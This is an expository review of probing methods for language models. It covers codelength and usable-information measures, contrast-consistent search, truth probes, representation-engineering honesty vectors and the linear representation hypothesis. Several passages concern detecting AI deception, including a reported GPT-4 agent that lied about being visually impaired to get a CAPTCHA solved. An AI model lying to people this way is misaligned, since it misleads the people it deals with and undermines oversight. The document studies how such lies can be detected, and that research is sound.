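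Together with the data-processing argument, the equation supports a stronger conclusion than the one Pimentel and colleagues drew. If two layers contain the same information about a property, I(T;R) is the same for both, so any difference between their cross-entropies comes from the KL term. When researchers ranked such layers, they were therefore comparing how far a given kind of probe, trained on a given amount of data, fell short of the best possible predictions. Pimentel and colleagues had treated this shortfall as an estimation error that a good probe should shrink. Reading a representation is the same as learning the task when resources are unlimited, but when they are limited, a probe has to learn much more to predict the property from some representations than from others.

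Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that the rival remedies are nearly equivalent. Selectivity, when measured in cross-entropy rather than accuracy, and the estimated gain both subtract the score on the real task from the score on a control. The error in each is therefore the difference between two KL terms, one for the real task and one for the control. If the randomisation is perfect, the two errors differ only by terms that don't depend on the representation.

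Neither control meets that condition, because an activation that identifies the word also identifies its random tag, and the control function keeps the word. Zhu and Rudzicz's experiment also gives less support than they suggest. They trained probes on multilingual BERT with more than 10,000 settings, ranked the settings by selectivity and by gain, and report that the criteria "highly agree". But the rank correlations were only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. They call these correlations high because they are similar to those between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion, but those are also weak, ranging from 0.06 to 0.18. The derivation shows that the criteria have errors of the same form, but someone who used one to choose a probe could easily have chosen a different probe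 with the other.

### Counting the cost of learning

Voita and Titov made the amount of learning part of the score. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a set of activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both had the same trained probe, she could use it to compress the labels. A label to which the probe gives probability p would take −log₂ p bits, so labels that the probe predicts well would take few bits. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to get it to him. The minimum description length is the smallest total for the labels and the probe together.

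The online code avoids sending the probe. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on the type of probe, its random starting weights and the training procedure. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels without any model, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to compress the next one. They retrain on everything she has sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. The codelength is

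L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ qᵢ(block i+1)

where qᵢ is the probe after i blocks, and qᵢ(block i+1) is the probability it gives to all the correct labels in the next block.

Consider 16 words, each labeled with one of four possible tags. The tags are real in the first case and random in the second. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the probe gives every correct tag in a block the same probability.

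| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Real tags: probability | Real tags: bits | Random tags: probability | Random tags: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | nothing | 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 3–4 | 2 labels | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 5–8 | 4 labels | 0.80 | 1.3 | 0.25 | 8.0 |
| 9–16 | 8 labels | 0.90 | 1.2 | 0.50 | 8.0 |
| Total | | | 8.5 | | 24.0 |

Without any probe, encoding the 16 labels would take 32 bits. After training on all 16, the two probes might well be equally accurate on new text, in which case accuracy would not distinguish the tasks. The codelengths differ by a factor of almost three because the probe learned the real tags from a few examples but needed many more to learn the random ones.

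Voita and Titov found the same pattern in ELMo. They used a probe with two hidden layers, a type that had scored poorly on selectivity, and sent the Penn Treebank tags in eleven blocks, starting with 0.1% of the data. On ELMo's first LSTM layer, the probe's accuracy was close on the two tasks, at 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for the control task. The online codelengths were 96 kilobits for real tags and 515 for the control task, or roughly 0.1 and 0.55 bits per word, compared with 5.5 bits per word without a probe.

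Voita and Titov checked this with a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights too. Weights that need less precision take fewer bits to send, so the method prunes the probe as it trains. The codelengths were similar to the earlier ones, at 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. The probe's two hidden layers started with 1,000 units each and ended with 55 and 35 for the real tags, but with 272 and 260 for the random ones. Zhang and Bowman had reduced the training data, and Hewitt and Liang had reduced the size of the probe, to reveal differences that accuracy did not show. Voita and Titov argue that both were indirect ways of measuring effort, and that codelength measures it without a search for the right amount of data or size of probe.

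Codelength was also more stable than accuracy. On ELMo's fixed word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones in eight of ten probe settings, while codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Changing the random seed could reverse the order of the two LSTM layers by accuracy. By codelength, the first layer was ahead, at 96 kilobits to 115, and it stayed ahead with every seed tried. Conditional probing later confirmed this order, which is the reverse of the order by selectivity. On a larger corpus, the first layer of a trained ELMo had only slightly higher accuracy than that of a random one (97.8% to 95.7%), but its codelength was about a third shorter, at 192 kilobits to 294.

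A codelength still depends on the researcher's choice of probe type for the online code, and of prior (the starting assumption about which weights are likely) for the variational code. A different prior can make a different probe look simple. The total also grows with the number of labels, so 96 kilobits is meaningful only in comparison with another codelength for the same data. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) criticizes the measure because this growth has no limit.

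### Choosing a limit

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) raise the objection about priors in *Pareto Probing*. They prefer not to combine accuracy and complexity by a fixed formula, so they train many probes and plot the best accuracy at each level of complexity. Both ends of the curve are uninformative. If only simplicity counted, one-hot vectors would be the best representation, because the simplest probes can use little besides the word's identity. If only accuracy counted, they concede, probing would tell us about the sentence and nothing about the representation. The results also depend on the task. BERT had no consistent advantage over fastText on part of speech, but when probes had to recover whole dependency trees in English, the area under the curve was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText.

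Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the limit into the definition of information. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans, because someone with infinite computing power could decrypt it. For anyone else it is useless. Xu and colleagues therefore specify a family V of permitted predictors, and define the usable information as

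I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)

where H_V(T|R) is the lowest cross-entropy that any member of V can reach given R, and H_V(T) is the lowest it can reach without R. If V contains every function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, it is what the best possible linear probe could extract.

Suppose an activation has two independent components, a and b, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the property is whether they differ. The mutual information between the activation and the property is one bit, since a and b determine the property. The usable information for a linear probe is zero, because no weighted sum of a and b predicts the property better than a coin toss. If the next layer adds a component that is 1 whenever a and b differ, the usable information rises to one bit. A layer can create usable information in this way because the data-processing inequality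 doesn't hold for it. This explains why Alain and Bengio's probes became more accurate with depth, although no layer could add information about the image.

Hewitt and colleagues adopted this framework for conditional probing. They treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property, and a linear probe tests whether a linear function can recover that property. Pimentel and colleagues had inferred from the data-processing inequality that probing may not be well founded. Hewitt and colleagues infer instead that the purpose of probing was never to estimate mutual information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) still uses the framework, describing usable information as an "observer-relative" generalisation of Shannon information.

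Usable information, however, puts no limit on training data, so it gives the same score to a representation from which a probe can learn a property in ten examples and one from which it needs a million. Pimentel and Cotterell acknowledge that the 2020 analysis considered only the limit of unlimited data, where there is no point in using a pretrained network. To tell such representations apart, they proposed Bayesian mutual information, which measures how much an activation improves a probe's predictions after the probe has seen a particular dataset. This value can be negative. With very few labelled examples of English dependencies, probes did worse with activations from BERT and related models than without them, because the probes overfitted to the long vectors. With more data, the activations helped. In part-of-speech tagging, even random word vectors slowly caught up with fastText, as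 they should if the two contain the same information.

By 2021 both sides had come to frame probing in terms of extractability. The useful question is how well a particular kind of probe, trained on a particular number of examples, can predict part of speech from a layer. Whether the layer contains part of speech at all can be answered without a probe. A linear probe trained on a thousand labelled examples is a good choice, as long as the researcher reports the result as a fact about that probe on that layer. The theory doesn't determine how to limit the probe, and Hewitt and colleagues deliberately avoid naming a correct limit. Pimentel and colleagues had suggested a reason to prefer simple probes, that they may reveal whether information is arranged so that later stages of a system can easily use it. Choosing a probe would then mean guessing what the rest of the network can use.

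## How did probing return with truth probes and representation engineering?

In his 2021 review, Belinkov concluded from this dispute that absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to defend. With better controls, researchers could still make relative claims, for example that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another. They might also use interventions to find out which properties a model uses. He advised researchers to pick the controls that suit their question and did not expect them to run every control in every study. He also conceded that probing had so far led to few improvements in the models.

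### Distrusted, not abandoned

Researchers kept probing, though the critics had made them more careful about what a probe's score means. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) lists several studies from 2021 and 2022 on whether language models encode a model of the world, including one on colour. Li, Cotterell and Sachan proposed their prompt-based probe in 2022. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, still called linear probes "a common tool" for locating concepts in a network.

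The people who made probes prominent again mostly came from AI safety and interpretability research rather than computational linguistics. They built on only some of the older literature. Marks and Tegmark, for instance, cite Alain and Bengio but not Hewitt and Liang.

Researchers now used probes to study whether a model's output matches what the model internally treats as true, rather than to study grammar. Marks and Tegmark give the example of an agent based on GPT-4 that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to be visually impaired. It had already written in its scratchpad that it should not reveal that it was a robot. The scratchpad showed that the agent was lying, but if a model does not write down its reasons, a probe on its activations might still find traces of them.

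In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the general problem as "eliciting latent knowledge", or how to extract the knowledge stored in a model when humans cannot check the answer. They treated it as a theoretical problem and looked for a method that would work in the worst case. A group at Berkeley and Peking University instead tested how far they could get with existing models.

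### Contrast-consistent search

An ordinary truth probe needs statements that somebody has labelled true or false, which is a problem if the aim is to learn things from the model that people don't know. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained a probe without labels. They relied on truth obeying rules of logic that few other features obey, such as the rule that if "yes" is the right answer to a question, "no" is the wrong one.

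Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts by answering each question both ways. "Are cats mammals?" becomes a contrast pair, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No". The model reads both, and the researcher stores the activation of the last token of each, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻). These two activations differ for two obvious reasons: one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one text is true and the other false. To get rid of the difference between the words, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation μ⁺ from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation μ⁻ from every "No" activation:

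φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺  and  φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

After this normalisation the two groups have the same average, so a probe can no longer tell them apart by the final word alone. A linear probe p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b) then gives each text a probability of being true. Training searches for the θ and b that minimise the average over all pairs of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The squared bracket is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other term is the confidence loss, which is zero when the probe gives at least one of the two texts a 0% probability of being true. The table shows both losses for four possible pairs of probabilities.

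| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

A probe could get a perfect score by assigning every statement a probability of 0.5 if there were no confidence loss, or a probability of 0 if there were no consistency loss. To answer a question, the trained probe averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). For the pair in the top row, the average is 0.85, so the answer is "yes".

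The losses don't determine which end of the direction means "true", because a probe that swaps true and false is just as consistent. Burns and colleagues tried both readings on each test set and reported the better one. This introduces a small amount of supervision, though they also describe a way to avoid it in principle, using statements joined with "and".

They tested the method on ten datasets, with tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews and answering yes-or-no questions. They compared it with the model's own answers, called zero-shot because the prompt contains no worked examples, and calibrated these answers by shifting the threshold until the model chose each option half the time. A logistic regression with access to the labels served as a ceiling. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five models. They also tested a sixth, T0, but left it out of the averages because it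 had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | Contrast-consistent search | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

Much of the average gain of four points comes from T5, where the method gained almost 13. The gain on the other four models averages just under two. I would not read much into the exact size of the improvement, but it is striking that a probe could match the accuracy of the model's own answers without seeing labels or outputs.

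A direction found on one dataset also worked on others. Trained only on Amazon reviews, the probe averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets, slightly higher than when training and test data came from the same dataset. This makes it unlikely that the probe had merely learned a pattern such as "Positive" being right more often than "Negative".

Burns and colleagues cared most about cases where a model's output is false but the model represents the truth internally. To imitate this, they put a list of wrongly answered questions before each prompt. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's calibrated accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. A footnote adds that models behaved similarly when the listed answers were correct, so the list may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy because it was unusual, not because its answers were false. They did not test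 the method on a model that was actively lying because they knew of no suitable setup.

They also tried a simpler variant. After normalising the activations, they took the difference between the two in each pair and found the first principal component of these differences, the direction along which they vary most. This reached 70.1% accuracy, only about a point less than the full method, so the contrast pairs and the normalisation seem to account for most of the accuracy, and the logical constraints for much less. That is a weakness, because the direction of greatest variation can reflect anything that differs within the pairs. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that once normalisation has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge.

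### A classifier for true and false statements

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell took the more conventional approach in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They collected true and false statements on six topics, fed them to a language model, and trained a classifier to predict from the model's activations whether each statement was true. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes the setup. The classifier has three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and outputs the probability that a statement is true. Azaria and Mitchell trained a separate classifier on each of five layers, ranging from the 16th to the 32nd (the last), in two models with about seven billion parameters each, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b.

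By the standards of 2019, this probe was suspiciously large. An activation in these models has 4,096 components, so the classifier has more than a million weights, about as many as the tagging probes with 1,000 hidden units. But Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Memorising facts about companies, for example, would not help it classify statements about a topic it had never seen. It could still pick up some cue other than truth that all six topics share.

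Researchers still use the classifier. *LUMOS* (2026) applies it to multiple-choice questions by scoring each answer and choosing the highest, and *OpenHalDet* (2026) includes a version with two hidden layers among the hallucination detectors it compares. But most later work on truth probes used linear ones. *Truth is Universal* (2024) presents this as the natural next step, because the work of Burns and colleagues suggested that a model's internal representation of truth, if it has one, might be a single direction.

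### Curated statements

Marks and Tegmark wanted to know whether a model has one representation of truth that covers different topics and sentence structures. Others had already reported that the earlier probes failed when statements were changed in simple ways, such as by adding "not". Marks and Tegmark thought messy data might be part of the problem, so they built sets of short statements that were clearly true or clearly false and that the models were very likely to understand.

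The statements in each set follow a fixed template, as in "The city of Baghdad is in China" or "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", both false. Other sets compare numbers, negate the statements about cities and Spanish words, or join two statements about cities with "and" or "or". To avoid a confound, they made one true and one false statement for each city and drew the false country in proportion to how often it appears in the true statements. Otherwise, statements ending in "China" might have been true more often than others, and a probe could have learned that.

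They took activations from three LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, usually at the punctuation mark that ends the statement. An intervention had indicated that information about the whole statement collects there. They plotted each set's activations along its two directions of greatest variation. In the two larger models, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups.

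To turn this into a probe they used an old and very simple method. Let μ⁺ be the average activation of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones. The difference-of-means direction and its probe are

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻  and  p(h) = σ(θ·h)

after centring the data. No search is involved, since one subtraction gives the direction. When the test statements come from the same set as the training statements, they use a corrected version,

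p(h) = σ(θ·Σ⁻¹h)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations spread out around the average of their own group. Ronald Fisher introduced this correction in 1936 as part of linear discriminant analysis. Marks and Tegmark prove that if both groups have the same bell-shaped spread and data are unlimited, the corrected direction Σ⁻¹θ is the one that logistic regression finds.

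### How the two directions can part ways

One may want an uncorrected direction even if the correction makes the probe more accurate. Suppose that activations have only two components. Truth shifts an activation by (1, 0) if the statement is true and by (−1, 0) if it is false. Another feature, unrelated to truth, shifts it by (2, 2) if the statement is about Europe and by (−2, −2) if it is about Asia. Here are the four possible activations, with their scores along two directions.

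| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, Europe | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| True, Asia | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
| False, Europe | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| False, Asia | (−3, −2) | −3 | −1 |

If all four kinds are equally common, the true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0). The difference of means is (2, 0), which is exactly the direction of truth. But as a classifier with a threshold at zero, it does no better than chance here. It gets two of the four kinds wrong because the continent shifts the score by more than truth does. Logistic regression gives the direction (1, −1), which classifies all four correctly because the continent's effect cancels out.

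So logistic regression classifies this data better, but its direction is not the one along which the model represents truth. If we add (2, 0) to the activation of a false statement about Europe, we get (3, 2), the activation of a true one. If we add (1, −1) instead, we get (2, 1). The logistic regression classifies this as true, but no statement in the example produces that activation. This is one reason to expect the difference of means to work better in interventions, and Marks and Tegmark found that it usually did.

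The logistic regression can also do worse on new data. On a topic where the continent is irrelevant and some other feature shifts activations by (0.6, −0.6) or (−0.6, 0.6), the true statements would score 1.6 and 0.4 along (1, 0) and the false ones −0.4 and −1.6, so all would be classified correctly. Along (1, −1), the true ones would score 2.2 and −0.2 and the false ones 0.2 and −2.2, so half would be wrong. The logistic regression direction was fitted to cancel a feature that no longer matters, which made it sensitive to another. The covariance correction has the same effect. If we add independent noise with variance 1 to each component of the original data, the corrected direction is proportional to (5, −4), close to the logistic regression direction. That is why Marks and Tegmark drop the correction when they test a probe on a different set of statements.

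The difference of means also has a weakness, because a simple probe can still pick up a confound. If three quarters of the true statements were about Europe and three quarters of the false ones about Asia, the averages would be (2, 1) and (−2, −1), and the direction between them would mix truth with geography. Logistic regression would still arrive at (1, −1), so it would handle this confound better.

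### From numbers to Spanish

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on one or two datasets and tested them on all the others, including messier ones from earlier work. They compared the difference of means with logistic regression and contrast-consistent search. The difference of means was the weakest on the 7-billion-parameter model, but all three methods did about equally well on the larger models.

In the most impressive result, probes were trained only on number comparisons using "larger" or "smaller", such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". On the two larger models, these probes classified the statements about Spanish words as true or false with over 95% accuracy, whichever technique was used to train them. Memorising which label goes with which word would not help here, since the number comparisons contain no information about what "nariz" means.

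Training probes on statements together with their opposites helped. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the axis that separates true from false "larger than" statements points the opposite way for "smaller than" statements. The model may represent something like "the first number is the bigger one" more prominently than truth, and this feature correlates positively with truth in the first set and negatively in the second. A probe trained on both sets can't rely on such a feature. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two sets already share an axis.

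A truth probe might measure how plausible a text is rather than whether it is true, because language models predict text and true statements are often more probable than false ones. To test this, Marks and Tegmark calculated the correlation between the truth of a statement and the probability that the largest model assigns to it.

| Set of statements | Correlation between truth and probability |
|---|---|
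| Spanish words | 0.95 |
| Cities | 0.85 |
| Negated cities | −0.63 |
| Negated Spanish words | −0.89 |

The negative numbers make sense because, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, and "France" makes the statement false.

They then built a control set of 10,000 texts that state no particular fact. Each ends in either the token that a LLaMA model considered most likely or the one it ranked 100th. Probes trained to separate the likely endings from the unlikely ones were good at distinguishing true from false statements about Spanish words, where plausibility and truth nearly coincide. They did worse than chance on the sets where true statements tend to be less plausible than false ones. The truth probes therefore detect something more than plausibility.

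Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control task, this one tests for a single, specific confound and works on whole statements. However, researchers have to think of the confound first. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" with their statements, because they deliberately chose uncontroversial ones.

Their results also left open why a model trained to predict text should separate true from false. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model predicts better if it tracks which kind of text it is reading. They trained a one-layer transformer on data with this pattern. It first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false along a line.

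### Reading vectors

Zou and colleagues published their paper in the same month as Marks and Tegmark, but had a broader aim. They wanted to find and control directions for many concepts, including honesty, morality, emotion and power-seeking, and called this representation engineering. Finding the directions, which they called reading, is a form of probing, and their basic method has three steps.

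For a concept such as truthfulness, "Representation Engineering" places each text between "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following" and "The amount of truthfulness is", then stores the activation at the last token of the prompt. For something the model does, such as being honest, the paper gives the model the same text to say under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest, and stores the activation at each token of the response under both. It then subtracts the activations in each pair and computes the first principal component of the differences. This is the reading vector v, and the score of a new activation h is h·v.

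Principal component analysis normally starts by subtracting the average, which would remove what the honest-minus-dishonest differences have in common. Zou and colleagues therefore flip the sign of every other difference, so the shared part points one way in half of them and the opposite way in the rest. This makes the shared part the largest source of variation.

"Representation Engineering" calls the procedure unsupervised and says that 5 to 128 texts are typically enough. Labels are used only to choose the layer and to decide which end of the vector means "true". "Unsupervised" is a generous description for honesty, since the instructions already act as labels. The procedure closely resembles the principal-component variant that Burns and colleagues tried a year earlier, but here the researcher chooses what differs between the two texts.

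Zou and colleagues tested the truthfulness vectors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They compared the vectors with the standard method, which picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, and with asking the model to rate each answer's truthfulness in words. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three LLaMA-2 chat models. The reading vectors have a range of scores because the team derived them from three different sets of texts.

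| Model size | Standard method | Asking for a rating | Reading vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0–58.9 |
| 13 billion | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6–54.2 |
| 70 billion | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9–69.8 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that the low standard scores are largely due to dishonesty, because the model gives answers that depart from its internal concept of truth. I think this goes too far. The standard method measures which answer is the most probable text, and a model can assign high probability to a common misconception without asserting it. When the researchers asked the 70-billion-parameter model for a rating, its score nearly doubled, so most of the gap closes without looking inside the model. The smallest model's result is more interesting, because asking barely helped while the reading vector added more than 20 points.

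The honesty vector distinguished held-out examples with an honest instruction from those with a dishonest one more than 90% of the time. Zou and colleagues turned it into a lie detector by adding up the scores from 20 middle layers at each token. In their examples, the detector reacts to lies and hallucinations, but also to a passage where the model only considers whether a lie would raise suspicion. These examples don't measure how often the detector is right. Adding the vector to the activations also changed how honestly the model answered.

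Representation engineering has since become a research field with its own surveys. One of them, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), bases the approach on the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions, but notes that not all representations are perfectly linear.

### Why expect a direction?

The idea that models represent concepts as directions is older than truth probes. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the difference between the word vectors for "king" and "queen" is close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", as if gender were a direction. The pattern did not generalize well. With one set of word vectors, accuracy on such analogies fell from 75% on one test to under 30% on a larger one.

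*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits Nelson Elhage and colleagues with popularising the modern version of the hypothesis in 2022. This version holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The survey found 2 papers using the term in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. The hypothesis therefore became popular after the first truth probes and did not inspire them. Burns and colleagues simply assumed a direction, and remarked that non-linear probes could also work.

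Kiho Park and colleagues made the hypothesis precise in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). They start from pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen", and distinguish three things "linear" might mean: that the differences between the words in each pair all lie along the same direction, that a linear probe can measure the concept, or that adding a vector to the activation changes the concept in the output. In the example with Europe and Asia, the best direction for measuring truth, (1, −1), differs from the direction that changes it, (1, 0). Park and colleagues show that the three meanings are equivalent under a suitable definition of angle.

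To see why angles are a matter of choice, consider the last step of a language model. It multiplies the final activation λ with an output vector γ for each token, and the products λ·γ determine the probabilities. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates the key observation. For any invertible matrix A, we can replace γ by Aγ and λ by (A⁻¹)ᵀλ, and every product stays the same:

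((A⁻¹)ᵀλ)·(Aγ) = λ·γ

The model behaves the same, but the angles between directions change, so the ordinary angle between two concepts has no special meaning. Park and colleagues choose A so that concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are at right angles. They call the result the causal inner product. In LLaMA-2 7B they found directions for gender, plurality and translation, among others, but none for the relation between a part and its whole.

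This made it more reasonable to look for a truth direction with a linear probe, but it doesn't prove that one exists. Lee and colleagues stress that the theory covers only a model's last layer. Most experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has explained why. Some concepts are not linear at all. For example, several language models represent the days of the week in a circle.

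A linear probe's accuracy can also depend on how the feature is labelled. Linear probes on a model trained to play the board game Othello identified black and white pieces with only 62% to 75% accuracy. When researchers changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that a claim of linearity should name the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses rather than a single one.

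### One bit per statement

The hypothesis also changed the reason for using linear probes. In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning kept their parse-tree probe linear so that it could not learn to parse by itself. Researchers who build truth probes make them linear mostly because they expect the model to represent truth as a direction, and because they can add that direction to the model's activations and observe the effect.

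A part-of-speech probe has to choose among 45 tags for every word, while a truth probe only has to classify a whole statement as true or false, so it needs only a single direction. On the activations of a model such as LLaMA-2 7B, this reduces the number of weights from 184,320 to 4,096. The training sets shrank even more. Hewitt and Liang had nearly a million labelled words, while Burns and colleagues usually had 600 contrast pairs per dataset. Marks and Tegmark's largest set of number comparisons left 1,584 statements for training, fewer than the probe's weights.

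## Does the control-task objection apply to linear probes on large models?

A linear probe on a large model often has more weights than training examples. It can therefore memorise its training labels more easily than the linear probes that Hewitt and Liang tested, and its accuracy on the training examples is uninformative. Memorised labels can help on new examples only if these share words, entities or templates with the training set. Whether the memorisation objection applies therefore depends mostly on how researchers choose their test data.

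### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings of a set of points a linear classifier can reproduce. There are 2^N ways to give each of N activations one of two labels. A probe without an offset fits a labelling perfectly if a hyperplane through the origin separates the two groups. Let C(N, d) be the number of labellings that the probe can fit when the activations have d components each and are in general position, meaning that every set of d or fewer activations is linearly independent.

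Now add one more activation, x. Every labelling that the probe could already fit extends to x in at least one way, because x has to fall on one side or the other. It extends in both ways if one of the separating hyperplanes can pass through x, since a slight tilt then puts x on either side. Making the hyperplane pass through x uses up one dimension, so there are C(N, d−1) labellings of this kind. Therefore

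C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1)

A single activation can take either label, so C(1, d) = 2, and the recursion gives

C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

If N ≤ d, the bracket contains all the binomial coefficients for N−1. These add up to 2^(N−1), so the probe can fit all 2^N labellings. If N = 2d, the bracket contains half of the coefficients, and by symmetry the probe can fit half of the labellings. As N increases beyond 2d, the share falls quickly. In two dimensions, a line through the origin can fit all 4 labellings of two points, 8 of the 16 labellings of four points, and 20 of the 1,024 labellings of ten points. An offset counts as one extra dimension.

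The table applies this to Hewitt and Liang's tagging data, simplified to two classes such as "noun" and "not a noun", and to Marks and Tegmark's largest set of number comparisons on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

| | Tagging on ELMo | Truth on LLaMA-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 950,028 words | 1,584 statements |
| Components per activation | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Examples per component | 928 | 0.2 |
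| Share of labellings a linear probe can fit | about 1 in 2^938,000 | all |
| Training accuracy of a difference of means on random labels | 51% | 99% |

The last row shows that a difference-of-means probe can memorise random labels even though computing it involves no search. Each training example is included in its own group's average, which shifts the difference of means slightly towards that example. If the components vary independently and equally, this effect is √(d/N) times as large as the noise from the other examples. The ratio is 0.03 for the tagging data and 2.3 for the truth data, which gives the two percentages. On new statements the same probe would score 50%. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, which lowers their effective number of dimensions, so the probe would fit random labels less well.

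Hewitt and Liang's linear probe could still memorise many random tags, because every occurrence of a word had the same tag. Activations for different occurrences of "dogs" resemble each other, so the probe had to fit far fewer than 950,028 unrelated points.

### What the test data has to rule out

Regularisation largely determines which of the many perfect solutions a probe learns. Weight decay penalises large weights, which a probe needs to exploit small differences between activations. To give two activations scores of 1 and −1 when they are only 0.01 apart, a probe needs a weight vector of length 200 or more. If they are 4 apart, a length of 0.5 is enough. Weight decay therefore pushes the probe towards differences that are large and common to many statements.

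A probe can still fit a pattern that holds only in its training set, so the evidence has to come from held-out data. A small training set helps, as it did in Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiments, because the labels the probe memorises cover few of the test cases.

Researchers can also overestimate a probe's accuracy if they use the test set to choose among probes. A probe that guesses at random on 100 balanced statements has an expected accuracy of 50%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The best of 80 independent guessing probes, one for each layer of LLaMA-2 70B, would score about 62% on average. Neighbouring layers give similar probes, so the real overestimate is smaller, but researchers should still choose the layer and the regularization penalty on separate data.

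### Shuffled labels are not a control task

A control can easily resemble Hewitt and Liang's without measuring memorisation. For example, in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) used a probe with 100 hidden units to predict whether two countries share a border from the representations of their names. For the control, they shuffled the labels across the whole dataset ten times and averaged the results.

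With labels shuffled in this way, memorising cannot help on the test set, and control accuracy was about chance for all six models (49% to 52%). The reported selectivities of 0.30 to 0.37 are therefore accuracy minus chance, and are slightly less informative than the accuracies because the control adds noise. BERT's probe scored 85.6%, and the probe on Word2Vec, an older set of fixed word vectors, scored 84.9%. But BERT's control happened to score 51% and Word2Vec's 49%, so Word2Vec came out as more selective.

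A probe could do well at predicting whether two countries share a border by memorising facts about single countries, such as that Iceland has no neighbours and China has many. This would help on the test set, because the same country can appear in both training and test pairs when the pairs are split at random. To measure how much it helps, one could assign every country at random to one of two groups and label each pair by whether both countries are in the same group. A probe would beat chance on new pairs only to the extent that it could recognise countries and memorise their groups.

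Hewitt and Liang distinguish their control tasks from earlier experiments with completely random labels, which tested whether a neural network can fit noise. Shuffling labels is useful for that test and for checking whether accuracy is statistically significant, but it can't show whether a held-out score comes from memorising.

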